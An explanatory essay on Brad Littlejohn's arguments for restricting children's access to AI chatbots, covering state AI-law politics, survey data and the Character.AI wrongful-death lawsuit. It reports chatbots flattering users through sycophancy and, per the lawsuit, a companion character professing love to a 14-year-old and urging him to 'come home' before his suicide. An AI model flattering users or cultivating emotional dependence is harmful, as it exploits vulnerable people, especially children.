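# Brad Littlejohn on AI chatbots, companion apps and children

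## Who Brad Littlejohn is and what he has written on chatbots and children

Brad Littlejohn is an American Protestant scholar and policy writer who campaigns for laws to restrict children's access to AI chatbots. Since early 2025 he has argued in magazines and policy papers that companies make chatbots seem human to keep people talking. He thinks children are the least able to resist this, and he wants the law to require a parent's consent before a child can use these chatbots.

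Littlejohn came to the subject from church history. He earned a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, then founded the Davenant Institute, which promotes the study of Protestant theology, and led it for ten years, according to his author page at WORLD, a Christian news magazine. At the start of 2025 he was a fellow in the technology and human flourishing program at the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative research institute in Washington. His author page at The New Atlantis, a journal on science and society, lists a 2025 book on Christian liberty, *Called to Freedom*. During 2025 he moved to American Compass, a think tank that urges conservatives to defer less to free markets, where he is director of programs and education.

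Littlejohn is also a board member and coalitions adviser at the Digital Childhood Institute, a child online safety group, and chairs the policy council of a coalition called the Alliance for a Better Future. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal that the coalition launched in March 2026 and plans to spend at least eight figures in its first year. Littlejohn is therefore often campaigning for the bills whose chances in court he assesses.

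A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers in conversational language. It runs on a large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and then train further to make its replies helpful and pleasant. An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or a user treats, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. The usual examples are Replika and Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities.

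Companion apps and general chatbots can run on much the same model. A companion app adds a persona and an affectionate tone, but a lonely user can turn a general chatbot into a companion without any change to the software. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots*, in First Things, calculates that as 1.2 million people. A law covering only products sold as companions would miss all of them, so Littlejohn's proposals cover chatbots in general.

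### The writings in order

AI began as a side theme in his work on technology. These are his pieces on chatbots and children, along with some related ones that show where the argument came from.

- January 2025, The New Atlantis. In *Stop Hacking Humans*, Littlejohn, Clare Morell and Emma Waters argue that many technologies make money by short-circuiting human nature, and that government should steer invention toward restoring human capacities.
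- January 2025, First Things, a magazine of religion and public life. Toscano, Morell and colleagues (2025), in *A Future for the Family*, urge conservatives to welcome innovation while opposing technologies that displace the family.
- March 2025, WORLD. In "Falling in love with AI?" Littlejohn warns that chatbots built to seem human exploit people's need for affirmation.
- June 2025, WORLD. In "Chatbots have rights?" he takes up a question then before the judge in the Character.AI lawsuit, whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.
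- Mid-2025, WORLD. A further column presents AI as a serious but avoidable threat to children's healthy development.
- August 2025, American Affairs, a policy journal. In *Beyond Safetyism* he proposes that conservatives begin regulating AI by keeping it from children until it meets design standards that suit them.
- September 2025, WORLD. In *The right's looming war over AI* he describes a widening rift between social conservatives and the technology-friendly right, and insists that politics can still steer AI.
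- 2025, American Compass. In the white paper *Teaching to the Tech* he argues that screens in classrooms have worsened results for students and that AI threatens to repeat the mistake on a larger scale. American Compass names him as the sole author.
- About October 2025, Mere Orthodoxy, a Protestant magazine. In "A Helper Corresponding to Him" Littlejohn looks to the creation story in Genesis to explain why lonely people are open to AI companionship.
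- March 2026, republished by The Aquila Report. Littlejohn (2026), in *Agency in an Age of Agents*, treats AI as a political problem about who answers for what machines do.
- May 2026, American Compass. Littlejohn (2026), in *Age-Gating for Contract, not Content*, argues that signing up for an app is a contract, and that a child should not be able to make one without a parent.

In *Call the Midwife*, his symposium essay on AI in schools, Littlejohn accepts that students should learn to use AI but denies that they should use it as a learning tool. He calls it unhealthy for children to form deep emotional bonds with "a next-token prediction algorithm."

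Littlejohn wrote two of the early pieces with others. Morell was his colleague at EPPC, and Waters worked at the Heritage Foundation. *A Future for the Family* is by Littlejohn, Michael Toscano, Morell, Jon Askonas and Waters, according to the Institute for Family Studies' press release for the statement, *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025). Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, signed the statement. It is Littlejohn's piece in First Things on this subject. *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots*, published in the magazine in early 2026, covers similar topics but does not bear his name.

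*Stop Hacking Humans* says little about AI, but it contains the idea on which Littlejohn built his later chatbot essays. Littlejohn, Morell and Waters define a "hack" of the human person by four features. It starts from a real desire, finds a technique that can satisfy it, bypasses the ordinary human way of doing so, and brings pleasure or profit now but damages health later. Their main cases are fertility medicine, smartphones, pornography and assisted suicide, and they mention AI partners only in passing, under sex and marriage. Saying that a technique "bypasses" an ordinary function assumes a view of what that function is for, and the three take theirs from a long tradition of thought about human nature. A reader who rejects their conclusions about IVF may still accept the argument about chatbots, but will have to base it on evidence of harm.

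### The fight over state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main spending and tax package. The ban would also have nullified state laws already in force. The House passed the package on party lines. At 2:30 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Littlejohn was part of the opposition. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, his announcement of the new alliance, he gives most of the credit to a bipartisan coalition and some to a few conservative policy people who had organized in a Signal chat. This is a participant's account, and it uses the imagery of David and Goliath. The group kept meeting, and in September 2025 it settled on the slogan "no preemption without protection," meaning that Congress may override state AI laws only if it passes strong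 protections of its own.

The lopsided final vote interested him less than how close the ban had come to passing. In the American Affairs essay, he explains why so many conservatives, after years of complaining about Big Tech, nearly gave it a decade free of state regulation. His explanation centers on "safetyism," his word for a politics of fear and excessive caution that he associates with the pandemic and the Biden administration. When President Biden issued an executive order on AI, Littlejohn says, the right saw it as another call to wrap something new in red tape, and talk of "AI safety" had come to sound partisan.

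He then sorts the familiar warnings about AI into three kinds and explains why each fails to persuade conservatives. Existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently cripples it, reminds them of climate activism and films about killer robots. Equity risk, the worry that algorithms discriminate, looks to them like a way of writing progressive ideals into software, and he cites a Colorado law that makes companies assess the impact of algorithms they use in hiring. He treats employment risk with more sympathy, but economists disagree about it, and most past predictions of technological unemployment proved false. He calls all three risks "almost entirely speculative" and thinks democracies respond badly to vague, distant threats.

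Littlejohn argues that children are different because the harm is already visible. He replaces the three old categories with four of his own (educational, epistemological, emotional and ethical) and holds that children are the most exposed under each. Restricting children's access also has practical advantages. Americans generally let adults make bad choices, but they already keep cars, guns, alcohol and tobacco from the young. A rule about who may talk to a chatbot would not affect medical research, robotics or weapons programs, which weakens the objection that regulation would give China the lead.

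Littlejohn conflates two tests here, whether a harm has already happened and whether conservatives will act on it. The two differ for equity risk. He objects to the Colorado law because of whose values it imposes, which doesn't show that the harm from biased hiring software is speculative. He is more careful about existential risk. He notes that experts are deeply divided and says that the warnings, however reasonable, have little chance of producing serious policy. Someone could accept this political forecast and still believe that the danger is real and close.

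Littlejohn's September 2025 column in WORLD opens with technology executives dining with the president at the White House, Mark Zuckerberg seated beside him, on the same day that Senator Josh Hawley attacked the AI companies at the National Conservatism Conference a few blocks away. Littlejohn sided with Hawley but argued that one can denounce a business model or an ideology without denouncing the technology. Late in 2025 the president signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March the White House released a national framework that *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (Axios, 2026) describes as light-touch. Littlejohn's alliance launched three days later. By June, *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (Ehrett, 2026) was declaring the partnership between Big Tech and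 social conservatives over. In Ehrett's view, Big Tech had been in control and social conservatives had been deceived.

State legislation is better evidence for Littlejohn. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, sees the number as a symptom of the reflex to protect children that every new technology sets off. She argues that "moral panic" produces bans and age checks that do not work. Her argument counts against the claim that child safety is the sober place to begin. Legislators may act quickly because the harm is plain or because the subject frightens parents, and we cannot tell which from the number of bills.

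### Whether visible harm is the right place to begin

The more serious problem with his ordering is that some risks cannot wait. Acting on visible harm makes sense when harms come one at a time and people can correct the product afterward, but it fails when the first clear case would be a catastrophe. Littlejohn himself names such cases when he lists what his proposal leaves out: models that run out of control, and people who use them to release biological weapons or mount enormous cyberattacks. He says regulating these will take careful thought and special expertise, which seems like a reason to start early.

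His own historical example supports the same point. Against those who say a race with China leaves no time for caution, he replies that the United States did not test warheads over Kansas or let every well-funded entrepreneur open a weapons laboratory, and that it tightly regulated civilian nuclear power. Much of that was precaution against accidents that had not yet happened. The parallel is imperfect, since people had already seen at Hiroshima what the technology could do.

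Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees with part of Littlejohn's diagnosis. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* says that some of the least sensible voices dominated the AI risk debate in 2023 and 2024, that they used off-putting language, and that a backlash was inevitable. But he regrets that political fashion then swung toward opportunity, because the technology doesn't change with political fashion. If he is right, the mood Littlejohn wants to work with is part of the danger.

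Some conservatives also doubt that the mood is so fixed. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, spoke about extinction risk at the National Conservatism Conference, and Littlejohn reports that he called AI developers "betrayers of our species." In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong as geoffreymiller, Miller says that stopping reckless development of advanced AI should not be a partisan cause. The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* argues in religious terms that machines made by fallen people will inherit their makers' flaws and need constraint, as governments do. The argument can therefore be made in conservative terms, but a conference speech and a magazine essay are weak evidence on whether it wins votes.

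Littlejohn's answer is that lawmakers should tackle measurable harms first, which he writes will give them the experience and the political categories they need for "larger but murkier AI challenges." Checking ages seems unlikely to teach a regulator much about testing a model for knowledge of weapons. The coalition seems more likely to help with those later challenges. The ban it helped defeat would have stopped states from legislating on any kind of AI risk, so people who mobilized largely for the sake of families also preserved states' ability to pass laws on catastrophic risks.

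His agenda has widened since. The alliance he helped found has three policy pillars, and only the first concerns the family. The second covers workers and creators whose jobs AI may take, the employment risk he had set aside seven months earlier. The third covers national security and whether citizens will "cede power to forces beyond democratic control." *Agency in an Age of Agents*, from the same month, is about accountability for AI systems that act on their own. This looks more like the next step in his sequence than a change of mind. In the American Compass brief of May 2026, he returns to children and mentions AI companions in one sentence of a long list of online dangers that also includes addictive feeds, eating disorders and sexual predators.

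## How chatbots harm children, in Littlejohn's account

Littlejohn believes chatbots harm people by meeting a healthy need with a counterfeit. He explains this most fully in the Mere Orthodoxy essay, which is about adults as much as children and starts from Genesis 2.

### Adam, Narcissus and ChatGPT

In that chapter God puts Adam to work in a garden and has him name the animals, and only then creates Eve. The usual explanation for the order is that no animal made good company, but Littlejohn thinks the work matters too. The Hebrew phrase for Eve means something like "a helper corresponding to" Adam, a counterpart who meets him face to face. God could call his own work good, but Adam is not self-sufficient and needs someone else to be glad of what he has done. So Littlejohn does not treat the craving for affirmation as vanity, although he thinks the Fall has distorted it. A student delighted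 by a teacher's "well done" is happy that the work pleased someone.

Littlejohn contrasts Adam with Narcissus, the youth of Greek myth who fell in love with his reflection in a pool. He says people misread the story as one about self-love, when Narcissus thought he was looking at someone else. Eve saves Adam from that mistake because she is like him but is a different person. A chatbot that repeats users' own opinions back to them in a warm tone is like the pool.

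Littlejohn argues that ChatGPT arrived after 25 years of life on screens had left people hungry for approval and used to poor substitutes for it. Office workers send off a finished document and rarely see anyone's reaction. Young people, drawn to their screens, get fewer chances to do something useful for others and see them react with pleasure. Social media gave them likes and reposts instead, which can be counted but mean little, and they learned to chase more. Littlejohn admits that he does not know what effect ChatGPT would have had in a different age.

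Chatbots then supply the approval through sycophancy, their tendency to flatter and agree with the user. When Littlejohn suggested an itinerary for a family trip to London, ChatGPT replied, "That sounds a fantastic idea!" and he felt a momentary warm glow despite his cynicism. He says ChatGPT, unlike Character.AI and Replika, was not even built for emotional manipulation. In his view, people give in to chatbots because chatbots affirm them better than other humans do. The comfort then makes the problem worse by drawing people further from the relationships that could cure them.

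*Falling in love with AI?*, his earlier column in WORLD, adds an argument about people who never use a companion app. It draws on a New Yorker essay by the technologist Jaron Lanier, who worries less about openly sexual chatbots than about AI agents that book meetings and summarize email. Someone who spends hours a day with a cheerful assistant that remembers everything may grow attached without meaning to. Littlejohn adds that such an assistant's obedience, though useful at work, makes it bad practice for love, because other people's "stubborn otherness" forces us to mature. He thinks that once enough people prefer the easier relationship, everyone's expectations of love will change, and human love may become a luxury for those with time to spare.

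Some evidence supports the idea of accidental attachment. An article by The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website that interviewed Littlejohn in 2026, describes MIT research on a Reddit community for people with AI boyfriends. Its members mentioned ChatGPT more than any other chatbot, and most had started using AI for productivity. But people who join such a forum have already fallen in love, so the study can't show how often this happens.

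A reader who does not share Littlejohn's theology can still accept much of this, since researchers could test its claims that people who get too little human approval turn to chatbots more, and that doing so leaves them with even less. But it describes a lonely office worker better than a ten-year-old. His case about children rests mainly on a different argument, which he makes in American Affairs.

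### Four risks, and why he thinks they are worse for children

Educational risk is the most familiar of the four. Students hand their thinking to a chatbot, and many no longer regard this as cheating. Littlejohn expects far more damage in elementary school than in graduate school, because graduate students already have the skills that the chatbot replaces. He told The Gospel Coalition that children might pick up many interesting facts from AI but would forget them, since memory depends largely on effort. The same article describes an experiment in which students with ChatGPT did far better on math problems than students with only their notes, then did worse when they had to solve similar problems alone. It also reports that carefully built AI tutors can help, at least in narrow math and science subjects that proceed step by step.

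Epistemological risk concerns what people can know. Littlejohn complains that chatbots invent facts and citations, tailor answers to the user's worldview and avoid admitting ignorance, because "I don't know" tends to end a conversation. His complaint about accuracy, unlike the one about tailoring, depends on the models available when he wrote in August 2025. Children are still learning to tell what is real, and he expects them to become cynical and stop caring about truth because everything might be fake. They do not seem to be that cynical yet. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that only 35 percent knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.

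The emotional risk is that children will come to depend on an artificial confidant. Adults can compare a chatbot with the friendships they have had, but Littlejohn worries that children do not yet understand human relationships well enough to see what a chatbot lacks.

Littlejohn describes two ethical risks. People who boss around something that seems human may grow callous toward real humans, and when a chatbot causes harm, nobody may be clearly responsible. When he explains why children are more exposed, he mentions only responsibility, arguing that children are easily victimized. It is odd that he leaves out callousness, since it is a habit and people form habits in childhood.

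Littlejohn's central claim about children is that people learn to relate to human beings almost exclusively by relating to human beings. Children have to experience tones of voice, angry outbursts, inconsistency, loyalty and betrayal, and learn how to rebuild a broken friendship. A chatbot that is always available and flattering offers no practice in any of this, so he calls it worse than a poor substitute.

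The argument has the advantage of applying even if the chatbot never says anything harmful. But much depends on whether chatbots replace time with people. A child who chats with one for ten minutes and then spends the afternoon with friends still gets the practice. According to figures cited in the Gospel Coalition article, almost 20 percent of teenagers who have used AI companions spent at least as much time with AI as with friends, and a third had chosen to discuss something important with AI instead of a person. So chatbots do replace some time with people, but most of these teenagers still spent more time with their friends.

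Littlejohn could answer that flattery teaches bad habits even when a chatbot doesn't take another person's place. The article mentions a study that gives this some support, in which sycophantic AI made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair damaged relationships.

### Interface and capabilities

Littlejohn accepts that chatbots are a small part of what AI can do, and he uses the point in his argument. He separates an AI product's interface, meaning how it talks to people, from its capabilities, meaning what the underlying model can do. Curing cancer or automating a factory takes capabilities, but he argues that most of the harm in his four categories comes from the interface.

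He asks readers to imagine a superintelligent system with a text-only interface as primitive as that of MS-DOS, an operating system for early personal computers. If it spoke, it would use clipped, robotic tones like those of C-3PO in *Star Wars*. It could provide just as much information, but its users would keep noticing that they were talking to a machine.

Littlejohn says companies build pleasant, seductive interfaces because these hold attention best, and the internet rewards whatever holds attention. AI companies need cash for data centers and have investors to repay, so he expects them to make money from attention as social media companies have. He bases this mostly on the history of social media. More direct evidence comes from Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, who joked in a podcast interview that the company was trying to replace "your mom" rather than Google.

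The distinction is useful but less clean than the MS-DOS example suggests. ChatGPT won Littlejohn over with the wording of plain text on a screen, so "interface" has to include tone, which developers produce partly by training the model itself. Some of his risks would also remain if the tone changed. Students could still hand in essays the chatbot wrote, and it could still invent citations. A dull interface would reduce the emotional risk most, and that is the risk he takes most seriously.

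### How many children use chatbots this way

Littlejohn writes that 42 percent of adults regularly use chatbots for emotional support or friendship, citing only a "recent global study." He very likely means the survey reported in *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, for which the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project surveyed about 1,058 people in 70 countries. It found that 42.8 percent used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week. That wording does not mention friendship, and "personal issues" could include practical problems such as a dispute with a landlord.

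The sample is a bigger problem, because participants came through Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and people who sign up for these probably use AI more than their neighbors do. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, explains that quotas matched the world's regions by population, but that where participants were hard to find, spots went to whoever came first.

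American surveys give lower numbers. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27 percent of internet-using adults interact socially with AI, a broader category. Pew's ranking conflicts with a Harvard Business Review study that Littlejohn cites in American Affairs, which ranked "therapy and companionship" as the most common use.

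He adds, without a source, that the numbers are even higher among youth. This is true of young adults, whose rate is twice that of adults as a whole in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), but it is doubtful for teenagers. Surveys of minors appear to contradict each other because their questions differ. The main ones are *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children and media; *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), by McClain, Anderson and colleagues at the Pew Research Center; *Talking to machines* (2026), by Australia's eSafety Commissioner; and *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

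| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 US teens aged 13–17, spring 2025 | Ever using an AI companion, including ChatGPT or Claude used as one | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17, fall 2025 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| eSafety Commissioner | 1,950 Australian children aged 10–17, February–March 2026 | Ever using an AI companion or assistant | 79% |
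| | | Ever using an AI companion | 8% |
| Ofcom | 2,004 UK children aged 8–17 and their parents, August–September 2026 | Using a chatbot in the past six months | 81% |
| | | Child users who wanted company or someone to talk to | 9% |

Common Sense Media's 72 percent figure is high because it includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once and those who used a general chatbot as a companion. Education Week (2025) reports that Michael Robb, a researcher at Common Sense Media, wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the models behind them. About a third of the sample came from a panel that was not recruited at random. In a narrower result that eMarketer (2025) highlights, one-third of teens in the same survey used companions for social or relational purposes.

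Only 8 percent of Australian children had used a dedicated companion, but 54 percent had used an assistant or companion for personal or social reasons, according to MLex's *Australian children turn to AI for personal, social reasons, report shows* (2026). Most of that personal use must therefore happen on ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT. This supports Littlejohn's concern about chatbots in general.

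*When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from Children of the Digital Age, reports that far more child users in the British survey, 53 percent, mentioned schoolwork. It cautions that a child who seeks advice from a chatbot might not describe that as company. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports the 81 percent figure for ages 11 to 17 only, whereas the 9 percent figure covers all users from age 8.

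Going by these surveys, perhaps one child in ten uses a chatbot for company or emotional support, and a considerably larger share has talked to one about a personal problem at some point. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 37 percent of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all the children surveyed.

### Whether it harms them

The 2026 Common Sense Media survey covered loneliness as well as AI use, so it comes closer to showing how chatbots affect children than usage figures alone do. Among daily AI users, 54 percent felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Lonelier children were also more likely to have discussed their feelings with AI (45 percent versus 31 percent).

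The survey questioned each child once, in March 2026, so it cannot establish which came first. According to the survey report, lonely children may be seeking support from AI, or relying on AI may be displacing healthy ways of coping. Future rounds will question new groups of children, so they won't show how the same child changes over time. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025), a British study, found that some children use chatbots because they have nobody else to speak to, and that vulnerable children especially treat them as companions. That fits Littlejohn's claim that people who lack human company turn to machines, but his claim that the machines then make things worse needs a different kind of evidence.

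The experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) offer some evidence on Littlejohn's account, though they did not study children. Participants exchanged about a dozen messages with either an AI or a human. The AI gave better support only to people who had chosen it, which counts against a general claim that chatbots are better than humans at making us feel affirmed. But the conversations also shifted the preferences of people who had not chosen the AI. If something similar happens in children, a school that assigns a chatbot for homework could change whom its students turn to later.

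Littlejohn went well beyond such evidence in his interview with The Gospel Coalition. He called emotional risk "the biggest thing" and said it was "almost biochemically impossible" for a child not to get hooked on some of these products, given how far companies had gone in designing them to hack human psychology. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 20 percent of children who used AI said going without it for a month would be very or somewhat hard, and 48 percent said it would not be hard at all. Even among daily users, only 42 percent expected difficulty.

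Children may underestimate their own dependence, and the survey's definition of "AI" included search summaries and writing tools, which few people would expect to be addictive. Littlejohn's claim was only about "some of these things," and companion apps may well be harder to resist. The Gospel Coalition article reports that Character.AI's users average two hours a day. But he offers no biochemical evidence, and if resisting were nearly impossible, far more of the daily users should have said that stopping would be hard. The survey results fit a more modest claim, that a substantial minority of frequent users are becoming dependent.

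Dean Ball, a policy analyst, takes nearly the opposite view in *On AI and Children*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2026. He rejects the comparison with social media that Littlejohn relies on. Social media users can scroll through other people's posts without thinking of anything themselves, but a chatbot user starts with a blank box and has to write something, so Ball thinks using a chatbot is closer to making something. He says Claude has offered his wife friendly words of comfort after hard days with their new baby, and he sees nothing wrong with that or with similar exchanges between a child and a model. If a child is struggling with homework or a problem at school, he writes, it is "fine, probably even healthy" to talk it out with a model.

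Ball accepts that such relationships can become unhealthy, and that there have been tragedies among children who used companion apps or general chatbots such as ChatGPT. He associates these cases mainly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and to a lesser extent with other models from that time. If he is right, companies can change how a chatbot treats people while still improving its capabilities, as Littlejohn's distinction implies. He and Littlejohn disagree about what will make companies do this. Ball thinks lawsuits are already a powerful incentive, and credits them with pushing OpenAI toward age detection and parental controls.

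Ball's evidence that talking to a model is healthy comes mostly from his own life, and he mentions that he has a rich and diverse social life. On Littlejohn's account, such a person should be safe. A better test is a ninth grader whose mother, Emily Heide, spoke to The Gospel Coalition. When the girl felt anxious, she asked ChatGPT what to do, and it advised her on how to reach out to a friend. Heide said she wished her daughter would talk to her instead. Ball could point out that the chatbot sent the girl back to a person, but Littlejohn would ask why she had gone to the chatbot first.

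## The Character.AI lawsuit and whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. In Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company.

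Garcia says her son downloaded the app in April 2023 and spent most of his time on it with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and quit his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. The character told him that it loved him and asked him to take no romantic interest in other women. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged a few last messages with the character, which asked him to come home to it as soon as possible. He died soon afterward.

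This account comes from Garcia's complaint, as Judge Anne Conway summarized it in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the case, and a judge deciding such a request assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether the law would allow the claims. Garcia's allegations never went to trial.

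### The defense and Judge Conway's order

The First Amendment stops the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts apply it to private lawsuits too, because the threat of damages can silence a speaker as effectively as a fine. Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive what the characters tell them, and that Garcia's suit would take that right away. The company had supporting precedents. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that courts have often dismissed suits that blame media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

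In her ruling of May 21, 2025, Conway first allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights. People normally cannot go to court over someone else's rights, but judges make exceptions for sellers. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

The company still had to show that the characters' output was speech. Its lawyers had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that they had not explained *how* the two were alike. The Supreme Court held that games are protected because they communicate ideas, through means such as dialogue and plot, and she wanted to know whether a language model's output does the same.

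Conway found some guidance in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in that case that an algorithm built to delete posts supporting a certain position carries out a human choice. Barrett was less sure about a platform that leaves the judgment of what is "hateful" to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second example, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that it is speech.

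The judge put off deciding whether chatbot outputs are speech. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, overstates the ruling when it says she concluded that the outputs lack the human intent that speech requires.

Garcia also relied on product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective or dangerous product. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, so Conway allowed the claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not those about ideas expressed inside it. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed, including negligence and deceptive trade practices.

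Conway's division fits Littlejohn's argument, since much of what she called design is what he calls interface. But it has the same weakness as his, because she counted the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and typing "Uhm," as design, even though they are part of the text.

### Littlejohn's argument

Littlejohn published *Chatbots have rights?* a few weeks after the ruling. He starts from Conway's remark that speech communicates ideas. He argues that a chatbot without consciousness has no ideas to express, and that only a few Silicon Valley enthusiasts believe chatbots are conscious. Even if one became conscious, its speech would not be human speech, which he says is the only kind the First Amendment is meant to protect.

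To support his view, Littlejohn cites a separate opinion in *Moody* by Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. Alito observed that even the people who build AI models do not really understand why the models make the decisions they do, and he asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones. Littlejohn thinks this worry applies even more to Character.AI, because its characters hold conversations that go far beyond anything their programmers knew or intended, while an algorithm that sorts posts at least performs a task for the company.

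The quotation from Alito gives Littlejohn less support than he needs, because Alito was asking questions and only two other justices joined him. The majority in *Moody* treated a platform's selection of other people's posts as expression. The difficulty of explaining a model's decisions also does little to settle whether its output is speech. An actor who improvises a line may not know where it came from, but the line is still speech. Littlejohn's better point is that nobody at the company meant the particular thing the character said.

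He expects the companies to fall back on the argument that the platform and its characters are their designers' artistic expression, even if the individual replies are not. He notes that video game makers have generally avoided product liability this way. He blames the courts for gradually widening "speech" during the 20th century to include expressive conduct, which is action that conveys a message, such as burning a flag. He calls this a departure from originalism, the view that judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning. He can see why an actor in a silent film deserves protection, but finds it harder to see why a programmer should have it for every line of code, when even refrigerators run on code.

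### What about the listeners?

Littlejohn mentions early in the column that users might have a right to receive a chatbot's output, but he never answers the point. His arguments about consciousness and human speech both concern the speaker, but the company's defense did not require the speaker to have any rights. Conway herself quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's observation that the First Amendment is written in terms of speech, not speakers.

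The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, makes a similar point in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The group says it knows of no case in which anyone has argued that AI systems themselves have First Amendment rights. Conway addressed that idea in a footnote citing a 1983 decision about a talking cat named Blackie. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the judges held that Blackie was not a person.

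Littlejohn could reply that nobody can have a right to receive speech if there is no speech to receive. Conway reasoned in much the same way. But this reply depends entirely on Littlejohn's initial claim that words express no ideas unless a mind produced them.

Some scholars agree with him about that. In *Does AI have speech rights?*, a July 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli draws on a 2021 article by the AI researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They described a language model as a system that "haphazardly" stitches words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. Readers then mistake the result for something somebody meant. Navaroli concludes that such output is not speech at all. "Haphazardly" is a poor description of today's models, but the argument about intent does not depend on it.

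FIRE answers that people do put intent into a chatbot's output. Developers choose the training material and adjust the model until it answers as they want, and users steer the conversation with their prompts. FIRE considers arranging words into an intelligible message the plainest example of speech, no matter whose rights are at stake.

This argument seems right about a model's general character but less convincing about any one reply. A developer who trains a model to be affectionate has not chosen what it will tell a particular boy. The argument is also risky for the companies, because if every reply is the developer's own expression, the developer will find it harder to deny responsibility for what the chatbot told a child.

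FIRE's argument about consequences is stronger. The group asks whether, if AI output is not speech, the government could forbid chatbots to criticize officials or make them omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from answers about history. *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Libertarian Guide's legal commentary on Conway's ruling, asks whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticizing its governor, and answers "Of course not."

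Littlejohn's argument would allow such a law, because ChatGPT is no more conscious when it discusses the governor than when it flirts with a teenager. He could reasonably object that the law would keep citizens from learning things they have a right to know, but this objection relies on the listeners' rights that he left out.

He does not need to go so far. Speech can still lead to liability. FIRE itself points out that people are suing AI companies for defamation, which only makes sense if chatbots produce speech. Conway later said that Garcia's case would go forward even if a higher court reversed her First Amendment ruling, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). So a court could accept that the characters' replies are speech and still hear claims about how the company built the app.

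### The video game cases

Littlejohn's complaint about expressive conduct addresses the wrong doctrine. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because they communicate ideas, as books, plays and films do. Courts use the test for expressive conduct when someone does something other than speak or write, and a chatbot replies in words. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that AI output is speech and not conduct. Character.AI could still compare its characters to those in a novel even if the courts stopped protecting expressive conduct such as flag burning.

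Littlejohn's summary of the game lawsuits is broadly accurate but leaves out one of the reasons the makers won. In one case that Conway discusses, a mother said that a game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court found that the game was not a "product" because the alleged harm came from its ideas. That rule comes from product liability law, so it would give game makers some protection even if judges read the First Amendment as narrowly as Littlejohn wants.

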